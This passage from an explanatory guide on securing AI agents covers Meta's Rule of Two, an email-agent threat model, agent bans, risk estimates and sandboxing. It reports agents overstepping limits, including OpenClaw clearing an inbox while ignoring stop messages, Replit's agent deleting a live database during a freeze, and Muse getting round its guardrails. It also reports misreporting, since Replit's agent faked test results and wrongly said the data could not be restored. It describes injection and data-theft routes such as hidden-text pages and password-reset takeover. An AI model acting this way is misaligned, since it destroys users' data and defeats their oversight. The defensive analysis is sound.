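Willison liked the rule but objected that Meta's diagram originally labelled every pair of properties "safe". An agent that reads untrusted content and can change things may do harm even without access to anything private. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B includes access to any sensitive system, so an agent without B can act freely only where the results don't matter, such as in a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply is sound, but it makes the rule depend on correctly judging which systems are sensitive. For example, someone might reasonably leave a signed-out browser off the list, although a hijacked agent could use it to submit thousands of spam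 forms to other people's websites.

The rule also permits agents that can do great damage by mistake. One of Meta's examples is an internal coding agent that can change production systems, the live systems a business runs on, with as little human intervention as possible. To satisfy the rule, Meta filters out all untrusted data, which leaves the agent with only B and C. The filter makes an attack through content much harder, but the agent could still misunderstand a request and delete a live database. Meta says that the rule doesn't protect against agent mistakes or excessive privileges, and that developers still need least privilege, which means giving the agent only the access its current task requires.

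Meta allows an agent to switch between pairs during a session, but switching needs care. For example, an agent might research something on the open web, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Any hostile text from the web would still be in its context and could make it alter or delete internal records, unless it also loses the ability to change those systems.

Willison concluded that Meta's rule was the best practical advice for building such agents. It is a good quick test for attacks, but an organisation that relies on it alone will have no estimate of the damage the agent could do by accident.

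### An agent that reads mail, browses and sends

Suppose a consultant has an agent that summarises new mail and answers routine questions. It can read the whole mailbox, open any web page in a remote browser that isn't signed in to any accounts, and send mail from the consultant's address without asking. It cannot delete anything.

An agent with access to an email account and the web can reach the account's messages and attachments, as well as any other account that will send a password-reset link to that address. It can email anyone and connect to any web server. Strangers can put text in front of it by sending an email or publishing a page it is likely to visit.

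The agent has several ways to cause serious harm:

- **Theft by mail.** An email tells the agent to search for contracts and send them to an outside address.
- **Theft through the browser.** An email or web page tells the agent to open an address on the attacker's server with text from the mailbox added to the end. The server records the text. Nothing appears in the consultant's sent mail.
- **Account takeover.** The attacker asks an online service to reset the consultant's password, and the service emails a link. A planted message tells the agent to forward the link, or to open it and set a password of the attacker's choosing.
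- **False messages.** The agent writes to a client in the consultant's name with new bank details, or sends a resignation letter, as in OpenAI's demonstration.
- **Mistakes and overreach.** With no attacker involved, the agent attaches one client's file to another client's reply, or accepts a price that the consultant would have refused.

The trifecta identifies the thefts and the account takeover, and the Rule of Two also requires supervision, since the agent has all three properties. Neither rule says which capability to remove, and removing any single one leaves a serious harm possible:

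| Capability removed | Serious harms that remain |
|---|---|
| Sending mail | Theft through the browser; account takeover, if the agent opens the reset link itself |
| Browsing | Theft by mail; account takeover, if the agent forwards the reset link; false messages; mistakes and overreach in replies |
| Reading the mailbox | False messages in the consultant's name, prompted by a hostile web page; leaks of anything private in the task description |
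| Sending mail and browsing | None that the agent can complete alone, though its summaries and drafts may mislead the consultant |

Removing only the browser achieves little, because email both brings in hostile text and carries data out. Removing only the ability to send mail stops false messages, but data can still leave through the browser. With both removed, the agent can only read and draft. Even then, the program that displays its summaries must not load images from outside servers, and the consultant should be wary of links in them, since either could carry data out.

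The consultant could instead keep all three capabilities and narrow them. Meta suggests several ways to do this for a similar hypothetical assistant. One is to let the assistant process mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends. This blocks most messages from strangers, but a trusted colleague may forward one with the planted text still in it. Another is to let the assistant send new mail only to trusted recipients. This prevents theft by mail, but it wouldn't have stopped the resignation letter, because an employee's trusted recipients would surely include the chief executive.

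Having a person approve every outgoing message covers more of the harms. Egbon (2026), in *Claude can help manage your email inbox, but there are some risks*, also warns against letting Claude send mail without approval. For the browser, the consultant could use a limit that Meta proposes for a travel assistant, which lets it open addresses returned by a trusted source but not addresses it has put together itself. An attacker then can't have the agent add stolen text to an address. The agent must also be unable to open links from emails, or it could still use a reset link.

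With these limits in place, the agent can still read every message, but it can do far less damage. Without the consultant's approval, the worst it can do is produce a misleading summary, which could still matter if it leaves out a deadline. This protection depends on the consultant reading each message before approving it, and people who approve many requests often stop reading them.

### Which damage can be repaired

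In its guide, OpenAI asks assessors to consider which effects would be irreversible. Reading data can be a more permanent problem than deleting it, even though deletion sounds worse.

A deleted file is recoverable if a copy survives somewhere the agent can't reach. According to Google's *Delete or recover Gmail messages*, users can recover messages from the trash for 30 days, but not messages they have permanently deleted. The damage is therefore repairable if an agent can only move messages to the trash, but may be permanent if it can also empty the trash. In organisations that use Google's business service, administrators have 25 days to restore permanently deleted messages, except drafts and messages from the spam folder, according to Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email*.

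These time limits make quick detection important. A user will notice an empty inbox the same day, but may not notice that an agent has deleted forty old contracts until someone asks for one, and by then the 30 days may have passed.

Disclosure leaves the owner's data in place, so nothing looks wrong. Restoring a backup doesn't undo it, because the thief has a copy and can make more. The owner can limit some of the later harm, for example by changing a stolen password, but that doesn't take back anything the attacker read before the change. A medical history or a client's unpublished accounts can't be replaced the way a password can. An honest person who receives a file by mistake may agree to delete it, but the sender has to take their word for it.

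The assessor of an agent that handles confidential records should assume that any open route to the outside could lead to permanent damage. If the agent only edits files, a good backup that it can't access may limit the worst case to a few hours of lost work.

### Three documented cases

| Case | Cause | Access the agent had | Damage | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, February 2026 | Mistake: it lost an instruction to wait for approval | A real mailbox, with the ability to delete | Hundreds of emails moved to the trash or archived | Probably possible for 30 days |
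| Replit, July 2025 | Exceeded its task: it made changes during a freeze | A live company database | The whole database deleted | The user recovered the data |
| Google Antigravity, 2025 | Attack, staged by researchers | Source code, login credentials and a browser | Code and credentials sent to an outside site | The owner can replace credentials but can't recall the code |

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, had used OpenClaw for weeks on a small test inbox. She then asked it to check her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to. In posts that Willison reproduced, Yue explained that the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier part of a long session when the model's context fills up. The condensed version left out her instruction to wait, and the agent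 began to clear the inbox.

Yue sent the agent four messages between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., the last one reading "STOP OPENCLAW". It carried on until she ran to the computer it was working on and ended its processes. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had already deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in its settings.

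From the moment she connected her inbox, the worst the agent could do was delete everything in it. Her instruction to wait was part of the text the model was reading, and no software enforced it. Weeks of good behaviour on the test inbox were little evidence that the agent would follow the instruction on the real one, because the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reports that the agent afterwards apologised and saved a "hard rule" to its memory file that it must get approval first, but this rule is also only text.

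The damage was probably less permanent than the headlines suggested. The agent reported trashing and archiving the messages, and the commands in Yue's screenshots were for Gmail, which keeps trashed messages for 30 days. It is unclear whether she restored them.

Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry records that the agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything, although Lemkin had repeatedly told it not to make changes. It also reportedly produced fake data and false test results. No attacker was involved. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent later told Lemkin it had "panicked instead of thinking", but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause.

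The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway. Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered it manually, while in his own post, which LatestLY reproduced, he wrote that "the rollback did work". If he had believed the agent, he might have given up recoverable data. After an incident, people should check the logs and backups themselves before accepting the agent's account of the damage.

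Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced an automatic separation between development and live databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation limits the potential damage most because, if it works as described, an agent that ignores a freeze can destroy only the development database.

The third case was an attack that the security company PromptArmor demonstrated against Antigravity, Google's program for writing code with AI agents. Willison describes it in *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*. PromptArmor prepared a web page that looked like a guide to connecting a piece of software, with instructions hidden in letters one pixel high. These made Google's Gemini model collect credentials and code from the user's workspace. The model then had a second agent, which controlled a browser, send them to a malicious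 site.

All three parts of the trifecta were present, although the user had only wanted help with code. The second agent's browser provided a way to send data out. PromptArmor staged the attack, so it shows that the route worked but not whether criminals ever used it.

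## Refusing to use agents: when it is justified and what it costs

The surest way to stop an agent from leaking a client's records is to give it no access to them. In late 2025 and early 2026, the research firm Gartner, several technology companies and the Chinese authorities decided to keep at least some agents off work machines, though most left themselves a way to reverse the decision.

### Gartner's advice to block AI browsers

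In December 2025, Gartner, which advises large companies on technology, published *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*. The report defined an AI browser as one with a sidebar that summarises the page on screen or answers questions about it, and an agent that can complete tasks on websites, including those that require a login. Thurrott's *Gartner: All AI Browsers Should be Blocked for Foreseeable Future* quotes Gartner's advice that heads of security "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future".

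Only part of Gartner's case concerns attackers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists the risks in the report, including prompt injection and phishing sites that trick the browser into giving up a password. Gartner also warned that an agent might book the wrong flights by mistake, and that employees might have it complete their security training. Even when the browser's sidebar works as designed, it sends page content to the vendor's cloud, so a company can lose control of confidential data. A model that resisted every injection would not solve these other problems. Gartner thought it unlikely that anyone could eliminate all the risks, and suggested that organisations with a low tolerance for risk might have to keep blocking AI browsers for longer.

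Dennis Xu, a Gartner analyst, takes a more flexible position in Computer Weekly's *Why organisations must block AI browsers*. He would block AI browsers for now and pilot them once they are more secure and reliable. For companies that want to experiment sooner, he recommends choosing users who understand AI well and giving them only low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data or critical applications. Those users should watch the agent and stop it if it behaves erratically. He also recommends that the company switch off data retention.

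Xu advises companies to experiment with suppliers they already trust, and suggests that Microsoft's Edge browser would appeal to firms that keep their data in Microsoft 365 if it gained more agent functions. But Thurrott pointed out that Edge already met Gartner's definition of an AI browser, and Google was adding similar functions to Chrome. A company that strictly followed the December report would therefore have had to block the browser that comes with Windows. Xu's advice is easier to comply with because it depends on who receives the data and whether the company already trusts them with it.

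Gartner does not appear to have withdrawn or revised this advice in 2026. Xu wrote his article in January, according to its Japanese edition, *企業がAIブラウザを当面禁止すべき理由*. Gartner separately warned about OpenClaw, calling its security risks "unacceptable" and its design "insecure by default", as Security Boulevard's *The 'Absolute Nightmare' in Your DMs* (2026) reports. Gartner does not oppose agents in general, and in June it predicted that they would transform the management of complex data, according to Computer Weekly's *Gartner declares 'agentic AI' the next step function* (2026).

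The browser advice is dated, though, because OpenAI has retired ChatGPT Atlas, one of Xu's two examples, and at least one vendor's browser agents have become much harder to hijack. The concerns about mistakes and about data going to the vendor's cloud have held up better.

### The OpenClaw bans

On January 26, 2026, Jason Grad, chief executive of the web-proxy company Massive, told his 20 employees to keep OpenClaw off all company hardware and away from work-linked accounts. None of them had installed it yet. Wired interviewed Grad and other executives for a report that Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use* reproduces at length. One of the others, a Meta executive, had told his team to keep the agent off their regular work laptops or risk losing their jobs. He considered it unpredictable and feared it would cause a privacy breach.

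The president of Valere, a software company whose clients include Johns Hopkins University, banned OpenClaw soon after an employee posted about it on an internal channel on January 29. Valere's chief executive, Guy Pistone, explained that an agent on a developer's machine could get into the company's cloud services and from there to clients' credit card details and code. He also worried that OpenClaw was good at cleaning up some of its actions.

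Naver, Kakao and Karrot, three South Korean internet companies, barred OpenClaw from their networks as well, according to the security vendor Adversa AI.

These were sensible first reactions to an unvetted program that could do almost anything its user could. Ben Seri, co-founder of Zafran Security, told Fortune (2026) that OpenClaw's only rule was that it had no rules. Grad described his policy as "mitigate first, investigate second".

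A week after the ban, Pistone let Valere's researchers run OpenClaw on an employee's old computer to look for flaws and possible fixes. They advised limiting who could give it orders and putting a password on its control panel if it was exposed to the internet, but added that users have to accept that the bot "can be tricked". Pistone then gave a team 60 days to find out whether safeguards could make it fit for business use. Massive tested the agent on isolated cloud machines and, as SoylentNews recounts, soon released a product that lets OpenClaw agents browse the web through Massive's network. The company still kept unprotected copies of OpenClaw off its own systems.

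Meta changed course on a larger scale. By March, its employees had begun using personal agents such as My Claw, which could read their chat logs and work files and contact colleagues for them, according to Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg is building an AI agent to help him*. In September, Meta released Muse, a public agent modelled on OpenClaw.

The bans are therefore good evidence against putting an unvetted agent on an ordinary work laptop, but weak evidence against agents in general, because Massive and Meta were soon selling or using related products under conditions they had chosen.

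### The warnings to Chinese state bodies

In March 2026, Bloomberg reported that Chinese government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, had received notices warning them against installing OpenClaw on office devices (full report in The Star, *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*, 2026). Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report (Parashuraman, 2026).

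Some of the notices banned certain employees from installing OpenClaw on office computers and on personal phones that used the company's network. One of Bloomberg's sources said the ban extended to the families of military personnel. Other notices only required approval before use. Several organisations had to tell their superiors if they had already installed the software, so that someone could check it and perhaps remove it.

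China's policy was different outside the state sector. The industry ministry's vulnerability database published rules for using OpenClaw more safely, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*. Users were to run only the latest official version, limit its internet exposure, grant it minimal permissions and keep its audit logs on. Meanwhile, a district of Shenzhen proposed subsidies of up to 2 million yuan (about $289,000) for applications built on OpenClaw.

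Adversa AI took the combination of bans and subsidies as a sign that the government was conflicted. But it could equally be sensible to ban agents for some users and subsidize them for others. A leak from a state bank or a military household might do lasting damage to the country, while a start-up testing an agent on its own data mostly puts itself at risk.

### Low-risk work only: the position of six cyber agencies

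In May 2026, six government cyber security agencies published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which recommends limited use of agents rather than refusal or general use. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with two American agencies and one each from Britain, Canada and New Zealand. They advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest looking for a simpler solution first, such as abolishing a low-value process instead of automating it.

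Following this advice means refusing to use agents for most of the work that vendors advertise. It rules out even an out-of-office reply if the agent writing it can read the mailbox.

One of the agencies' scenarios shows how an apparently limited deployment can become dangerous. An organisation gives an agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts so that it can handle procurement, and reviews its permissions only at the start. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains all of the agent's access, which is enough to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because the attacker acts under the trusted agent's identity.

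Even without an attacker, an agent whose goal is to keep a system running as much as possible might disable security updates, since installing them requires a restart.

The agencies let each organisation define "low-risk", though they recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. They also describe controls for actions that are plainly not low-risk, including human approval for high-stakes decisions. Few organisations would need those controls if everyone followed the main recommendation, so the agencies probably want organisations to start with low-risk work and expect some to go further. They recommend increasing an agent's access and autonomy in stages and reducing both after failures.

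The agencies say that until security practices, tests and standards mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. They don't specify what would count as mature, so an organisation that adopts their position must decide for itself.

### Whether anyone can measure the risk

Gartner predicted that it would take "years, not months" just to understand the risks of AI browsers. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners argue that tests of agent security can give different results after small changes in wording, vary between scenarios and capture only part of real conditions. A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. The agencies conclude that these problems make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. On this view, an organisation that allows agents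 accepts a risk of unknown size.

The argument is partly right, since published attack success rates leave out mistakes and overreach.

A pilot can measure how often agents make common mistakes, which an organisation cannot learn by refusing to use them, but it reveals little about rare disasters. If an organisation runs 500 tasks without a serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.6%, by the rule of three (three divided by the number of trials). At that rate, 50,000 tasks a year would produce 300 serious errors.

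However, an organisation can often decide without knowing the probability. Almost any failure rate is tolerable for the agent that compares electricity tariffs, because someone can check its recommendation before acting on it. Uncertainty about the rate is a strong reason to refuse an agent only when the worst outcome is serious and no enforced control would prevent it.

### Losses that nobody can undo

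Gartner described the loss of company data to an outside AI service as "irreversible and untraceable". When a task carries that risk, even a small chance of failure can outweigh a large saving.

Suppose an agent that handles client records saves a firm £20 on each of 10,000 tasks a year, or £200,000 in total, and a leak would cost £5 million. The agent is worth using only if the chance of a leak in a year is below:

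200,000 / 5,000,000 = 4%

That is one leak in 250,000 tasks, or one every 25 years on average at 10,000 tasks a year. Several years without a leak would therefore give the firm almost no evidence about whether the agent was worth the risk. No test described in the published system cards comes close to establishing a rate this low for ordinary work. If a leak would also put the firm out of business, even a favourable average would be a poor basis for the decision, since the firm would not survive to collect the later savings.

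This is the best argument for refusal, and I think it succeeds for agents that can both read irreplaceable secrets and send data out. But if the firm keeps client records away from the agent, the calculation no longer includes the £5 million loss and no longer justifies refusing the agent.

A firm that refuses agents can still leak data, because people send files to the wrong address and fall for phishing emails. The relevant figure is therefore how much using agents would raise the chance of a leak, which is hard to estimate because few firms know how often their own staff leak data.

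### What waiting costs

If agents are improving quickly, an organisation that waits six months gets a safer product and loses only six months of benefit. Anthropic's browser results between May and July 2026 support this, since the newer model was far harder to hijack with the same attacks. Meta also put off releasing its agent Muse in April to make it more secure, its vice president of AI products, Vishal Shah, told Reuters (Khaleej Times, *Meta launches AI agent 'Muse' that can access other apps*, 2026). Each Muse agent runs on its own virtual machine in the cloud, and a separate agent monitors its plans and sometimes makes it ask for permission.

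The delay didn't make Muse reliable. In the week of its September release, employees testing it reported that an agent had worked around its guardrails and exposed someone's personal iCloud photos. No attacker was involved, and the user had only asked the agent to identify the toys in pictures of a child's birthday party.

Products also gain more access as they improve. Muse, for example, can connect to a person's email, calendar, payments, health apps and smart home. A later agent may be less likely to fail on each task but able to do far more damage when it fails, so an organisation that waits for agents to become safe could wait indefinitely.

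The other objection is that competitors will adopt agents anyway. Gartner (2026) reported in November that "AI-driven competitive displacement" had entered the top five emerging risks in its quarterly survey. This is evidence that executives worry about falling behind, but not that companies without agents are losing business. "AI strategy miscalculation" entered the top five at the same time, and that could just as easily mean adopting too much AI as too little.

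An organisation that waits to use agents also delays learning which of its tasks suit them and how much checking they need. It can learn much of this from a small trial on harmless work, so it loses least when it delays using agents for sensitive work but experiments with them elsewhere.

### Whether a ban is easier to enforce

A ban is simple to enforce. An administrator can check whether a program is on a laptop, but it is much harder to check whether a permitted program is behaving properly. Smith's *OpenClaw security best practices for CISOs* explains that ordinary security tools can detect OpenClaw's processes and its calls to other services but cannot distinguish legitimate automation from an agent that an attacker has taken over. A small organisation with nobody to configure permissions or read logs may therefore be right to refuse agents that a bank could use safely.

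Staff may ignore the ban, though. Javvad Malik of the security training company KnowBe4 told Infosecurity Magazine that blanket bans are rarely sustainable in the long term. Security Boulevard's *Gartner's AI Browser Ban* predicts that Gartner's ban will fail because employees under pressure to be productive always find workarounds. Neither gives figures on how many employees evade such bans, and the Security Boulevard article goes on to recommend a list of security products. Evasion is still a real danger. Vladislav Tushkanov of the security company Kaspersky told The National that when staff use outside AI tools on their own initiative, employers are likely to have no record of which systems were involved or what information they received. A ban that drives staff to use agents on personal accounts can leave the organisation with less control than limits would.

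A second difficulty is that agents are arriving inside software that companies already use. Security Boulevard names Microsoft 365 Copilot, Slack, Zoom and Google Workspace, and argues that a company can ban Comet and Atlas but not Microsoft. This is a good objection to banning particular browsers, but a weaker one to refusing agents in general, because many of the features it lists summarise meetings or draft text, which does not involve operating a computer. Administrators can also switch off many built-in features. Microsoft's *New in Edge for Business* (2026) announced in May that separate controls would replace the single switch for Edge's advanced AI features.

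Bans that name a product have a poor record, partly because products change. OpenClaw was first called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, so Grad's warning of January 26 used a name that was soon out of date. Tencent, Alibaba and other Chinese companies released their own versions, including MiniMax's MaxClaw. A rule from December 2025 that blocked only Atlas would now block nothing, even though OpenAI's replacements can do much the same.

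An allow list would stop OpenClaw under any name, because it blocks every program that isn't on the list. The chief executive of a large software company told Wired that the company permits only about 15 programs on its devices and that anything else should be blocked automatically, according to SoylentNews. Such a list wouldn't stop a new agent feature in one of the permitted programs, or an agent in a provider's remote browser, which an employee can open as an ordinary web page.

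A ban is easier to enforce than containment when the agent is a separate program on a machine the organisation manages. When the agent is a built-in feature or runs in a remote browser, a ban needs much the same settings and monitoring as containment.

### What refusal gives up

The benefit of an agent depends on how often it finishes the job, which can be scored in two ways. An agent that fills in nine of the ten fields on an expense claim correctly gets 90% with partial scoring but zero with full scoring. Completion rates on OSWorld 2.0, a test of agents on desktop tasks, are comparable only if they use the same kind of scoring. For most office work, the full score is more useful because a person still has to find and correct the wrong field.

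The user's time also has to be counted. Let H be the minutes a person needs to do a task by hand, p the chance that the agent completes it acceptably, S the minutes spent instructing and checking the agent, and R the minutes needed to clean up after a failure. If the person redoes every failed task by hand, the average time saved is:

pH − S − (1 − p)R

With a 30-minute task and five minutes of cleaning up after each failure, the results look like this:

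| Chance of acceptable completion | Time instructing and checking | Average time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8 minutes | 18.5 minutes |
| 70% | 8 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 40% | 8 minutes | 1 minute |
| 70% | 20 minutes | None (half a minute lost) |

These numbers are hypothetical, but the last row describes a common situation. Xu tells pilot users to monitor the agent closely as it browses. Users who do this for most of the time it is working may save no time. Supervision therefore takes the least time when a person can quickly check the finished result, such as a table of prices with a link beside each one.

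For office tasks, the evidence of large savings is thin. In ITPro's *Are AI browsers a golden opportunity for business*, security analyst Francis Fabrizi said that AI browsers get people through "drudge work" significantly faster, such as summarizing long meetings and booking travel. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, called the productivity gains real but questioned whether companies' security could handle an agent with so much access. Neither offered a measurement. In September, Hale (2026) reported in *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks* that agents were still not great at browsing on their own.

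Meta's experience also suggests that wide adoption doesn't guarantee value. Mint reported that AI use had spread quickly among Meta's employees, partly because it now counted in their performance reviews. Meta also explored shrinking some teams by as much as 60% while agents took over much of the daily work. Slashdot's *How Meta's Plan To Replace Workers With AI Agents Fell Apart* (2026) summarises a Reuters report that by August the plan had met an employee revolt and disappointing productivity. Meta was trying to reorganise the company around agents, so the plan's failure doesn't rule out smaller savings on well-chosen tasks. One Meta employee, for example, found Muse very useful for holiday arrangements.

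The evidence is better for coding. In September 2026, MIT Sloan reported a study in which Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. A company that estimated what it would lose by refusing agents from the extra code its programmers would have written could overestimate the loss several times over. Even so, 30% more releases is a lot for a software business to give up. Programmers can run tests on an agent's code, so it would be risky to apply this result to invoices or email.

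On this evidence, most organisations lose little at present by refusing to use agents for sensitive office work. A software company that refuses coding agents probably loses much more. A complete ban also gives up the savings, which may be small, from tasks that could do little damage, such as collecting public information.

### How to write a refusal that works

Before writing the rule, an organisation should find out which AI tools its staff already use. Premchand Kurup, chief executive of the security firm ParamountAssure, told The National that companies should first identify unapproved AI use that could expose customer information, then set up approved alternatives and clear limits on access. Assured (2026) similarly advises organisations to find OpenClaw using the monitoring software on company devices, then decide whether to approve it, add guardrails or deny it.

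Asking employees also helps, but those who expect to be fired for installing an agent will probably hide it. A short period in which they can report an installation without punishment would reveal more, including which tasks they found worth automating.

The rule should describe what an agent can do and what it can access. The table compares wording that is likely to fail with wording a firm holding client records might use.

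| Part of the rule | Likely to fail | More likely to work |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "OpenClaw and AI browsers are prohibited." | "No AI system may operate a browser, desktop or command line on any device or account with access to client data, whichever product provides it." |
| Enforcement | "Staff must not install AI agents." | "IT permits only listed programs, turns off agent features in them, and blocks unapproved apps from connecting to company email." |
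| Alternative | None | "For public research, staff may use the approved remote browser without signing in to any account." |
| Lifting the ban | "Until the technology matures." | "The head of security will review this rule on 1 March against the conditions below." |

A ban on agents has to cover personal devices that can reach company accounts. Some of the Chinese notices covered personal phones on the company network, but an employee can also read work email on a phone that never connects to that network, so account access is the safer test. The ban should also allow testing, as Valere did when it gave its researchers an old computer, or the organisation will have no way to find out whether conditions have changed.

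Enforcement should begin with settings that block agents even if an employee forgets the rule. Administrators should check these settings after major updates, because an update can add an agent to a program they approved without one.

An approved alternative gives staff a reason to comply. Microsoft says its data protection tools can block sensitive prompts and uploads to common consumer AI apps in Edge and send the user to Copilot instead. Microsoft benefits when people use Copilot, but the design is sensible because it gives a blocked employee a permitted way to finish the task. The alternative has to do a useful part of the job, and a chatbot that can't open web pages won't satisfy someone who wanted an agent to compare thirty suppliers.

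The condition for lifting the ban is the part that Gartner and the six agencies leave most vague. Valere's was better because it had a deadline and allowed for failure: if the team didn't think it could secure OpenClaw in a reasonable time, the company would do without it. For a ban on browser agents, the conditions for a pilot could be:

1. The vendor publishes an attack success rate for the exact product and setting the firm would use.
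2. Administrators can turn off each agent feature, and the vendor's retention of data, for all staff at once.
3. The agent's logs record what it read and did, and it cannot alter them.
4. The firm's own tests find no way for the agent to reach client records or send data to an unapproved address.
5. In a trial on harmless tasks, staff save time after counting supervision and corrections.

The first four conditions concern safety, and the fifth concerns whether the agent is worth having. If the agent fails the fifth, the firm can keep the ban without deciding whether the agent is secure. If it passes all five, the firm should lift the ban only for the kind of work it tested, and decide beforehand which failures would make it reinstate the ban.

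## Isolating the agent from the machine and the network

Isolating an agent sets some limits that hold even when the model follows the wrong instruction. In *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, Soldani (2026) distinguishes written instructions, which only advise the model, from permission rules, sandboxes and operating-system isolation, which software enforces. He argues that confusing these layers is the most common cause of losing control.

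Such limits work better in the operating system than in the agent's own application. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that an application can inspect a command before it runs but cannot monitor or control what the command then starts. An attacker can therefore reach a forbidden program through a permitted one. Limits in the operating system cover every process in the sandbox, however it started.

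### Seven ways to separate an agent

The options below are ordered roughly from least to most separation from the user's own computer. Several of them share a kernel with the rest of the machine. The kernel is the core of the operating system, and every program goes through it to reach the disk and the network.

| Choice | What it blocks | What it leaves open | Setup and convenience | Whom it suits |
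|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate browser profile | Sign-ins and saved passwords in the main profile | Accounts signed in to the new profile; anything outside the browser | A few minutes | Someone trying a browser agent on public sites |
| Separate user account | Other users' private files and open sessions | Shared folders, the network, the shared kernel | Short setup, then switching accounts and copying files | A household or small office with one computer |
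| Operating-system sandbox | Writing outside chosen folders; unapproved network addresses | Tools that run outside it; often, reading most files; the shared kernel | Short setup if the product includes one, but some programs fail inside it | A programmer who supervises a coding agent |
| Container | Files on the host that nobody has shared with it | Shared folders, credentials inside it, the shared kernel; the network, without a firewall | Some technical work, reusable across a team | Development teams and unattended coding |
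| Virtual machine | The host's files, processes and kernel | Shared folders, the network, accounts signed in inside it | More memory and disk space, and a second system to maintain | Untrusted code, or control of a whole desktop |
| Provider's remote machine | The user's computer and local network | Uploaded data, connected accounts, any link back to the computer | Little setup, but the provider processes the data | Firms without staff to run their own isolation |
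| Spare computer | Everything stored on the main computer | The local network, accounts signed in on it | The cost of the machine and its upkeep | Long trials of an unfamiliar agent |

A separate browser profile works only for an agent confined to the browser. A command-line agent running under the same user account can open the folders where both profiles keep their data, so the separate profile gives almost no protection against it.

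A separate user account relies on file permissions built into every modern operating system. The account should have no administrator rights, and the owner should check that it cannot open other users' folders. NVIDIA recommends running the agent as its own user where possible, in addition to sandboxing it. A separate account also makes incidents easier to investigate, because the system records the agent's actions under a different name from the person's.

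Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, both include an operating-system sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on. It works on macOS, Linux and WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows. Anthropic states that Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox on Windows itself. Codex's sandbox is on by default and has a Windows version. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands on the user's computer start with no network access and can write only in the current workspace.

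The sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex restrict writing much more than reading. By default, a sandboxed command in Claude Code can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold passwords. OpenAI says Codex can also read files almost anywhere by default. This helps programmers, whose tools need files from all over the system, but it leaves the network limit as the only protection for everything the agent can read.

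Microsoft is building isolation into Windows for other companies' agents to use. *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) announced an early preview of Microsoft Execution Containers, or MXC, in June. An agent's developer writes a policy that states what the agent may reach, and Windows enforces it. Process isolation limits which files and network domains model-written code can reach, and GitHub's command-line coding agent already uses it. Session isolation gives the agent its own user account and separates it from the person's desktop, clipboard and keyboard. Small virtual machines and Linux containers were planned but not yet available in June.

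MXC is a toolkit for developers, so most people will get it only through an agent whose maker has adopted it. InfoQ (2026) reports that Microsoft's own documentation and independent analyses warn against treating the preview as a complete security boundary. For a firm that needs strong isolation now, an ordinary virtual machine is one more mature option.

A container gives a program its own file system, which holds only what someone has put there or shared from the host, so the agent can't read the user's other files. Anthropic publishes an example container for Claude Code with a firewall that blocks connections to unapproved addresses. It supports unattended work, for which Anthropic considers Claude Code's built-in shell sandbox insufficient. Containers share the host's kernel, however, and NVIDIA points out that code inside one can exploit a kernel flaw to take over the machine.

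A virtual machine has its own kernel, which removes that direct route. NVIDIA recommends one for agents that run arbitrary code and says the extra computing load is often modest compared with that of running the language model. A virtual machine is the strongest isolation a firm can run on a computer it already owns, and it can run a complete desktop.

A provider's remote machine gives the user similar isolation without the work of building it. Cowork now runs in Anthropic's cloud by default. Each session gets a temporary sandbox that cannot reach private network addresses and is deleted when the session ends, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*. Microsoft rents out whole cloud PCs for agents, each with a managed identity, according to its *Windows 365 for Agents documentation*. The user loses some oversight, because the endpoint security software that watches a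 company's devices for suspicious activity cannot monitor a Cowork session. The isolation is also incomplete if the user connects local folders or a browser to Cowork through the desktop app, because the cloud session can then reach the user's computer.

A spare computer is the easiest option to understand. Valere's researchers used one to examine OpenClaw after the company banned it. The owner should wipe the computer first and not sign in to any personal accounts. It should also be on a guest network, because on the ordinary office network it could reach shared drives and other people's machines. In that respect, a spare computer on the office Wi-Fi is less isolated than a virtual machine with no network connection.

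### A perfect virtual machine and an open mailbox

Suppose a bookkeeper runs an agent in a virtual machine with no flaws, so nothing inside it can read files or start programs on her laptop. She signs in to her work email inside the virtual machine so the agent can file invoices.

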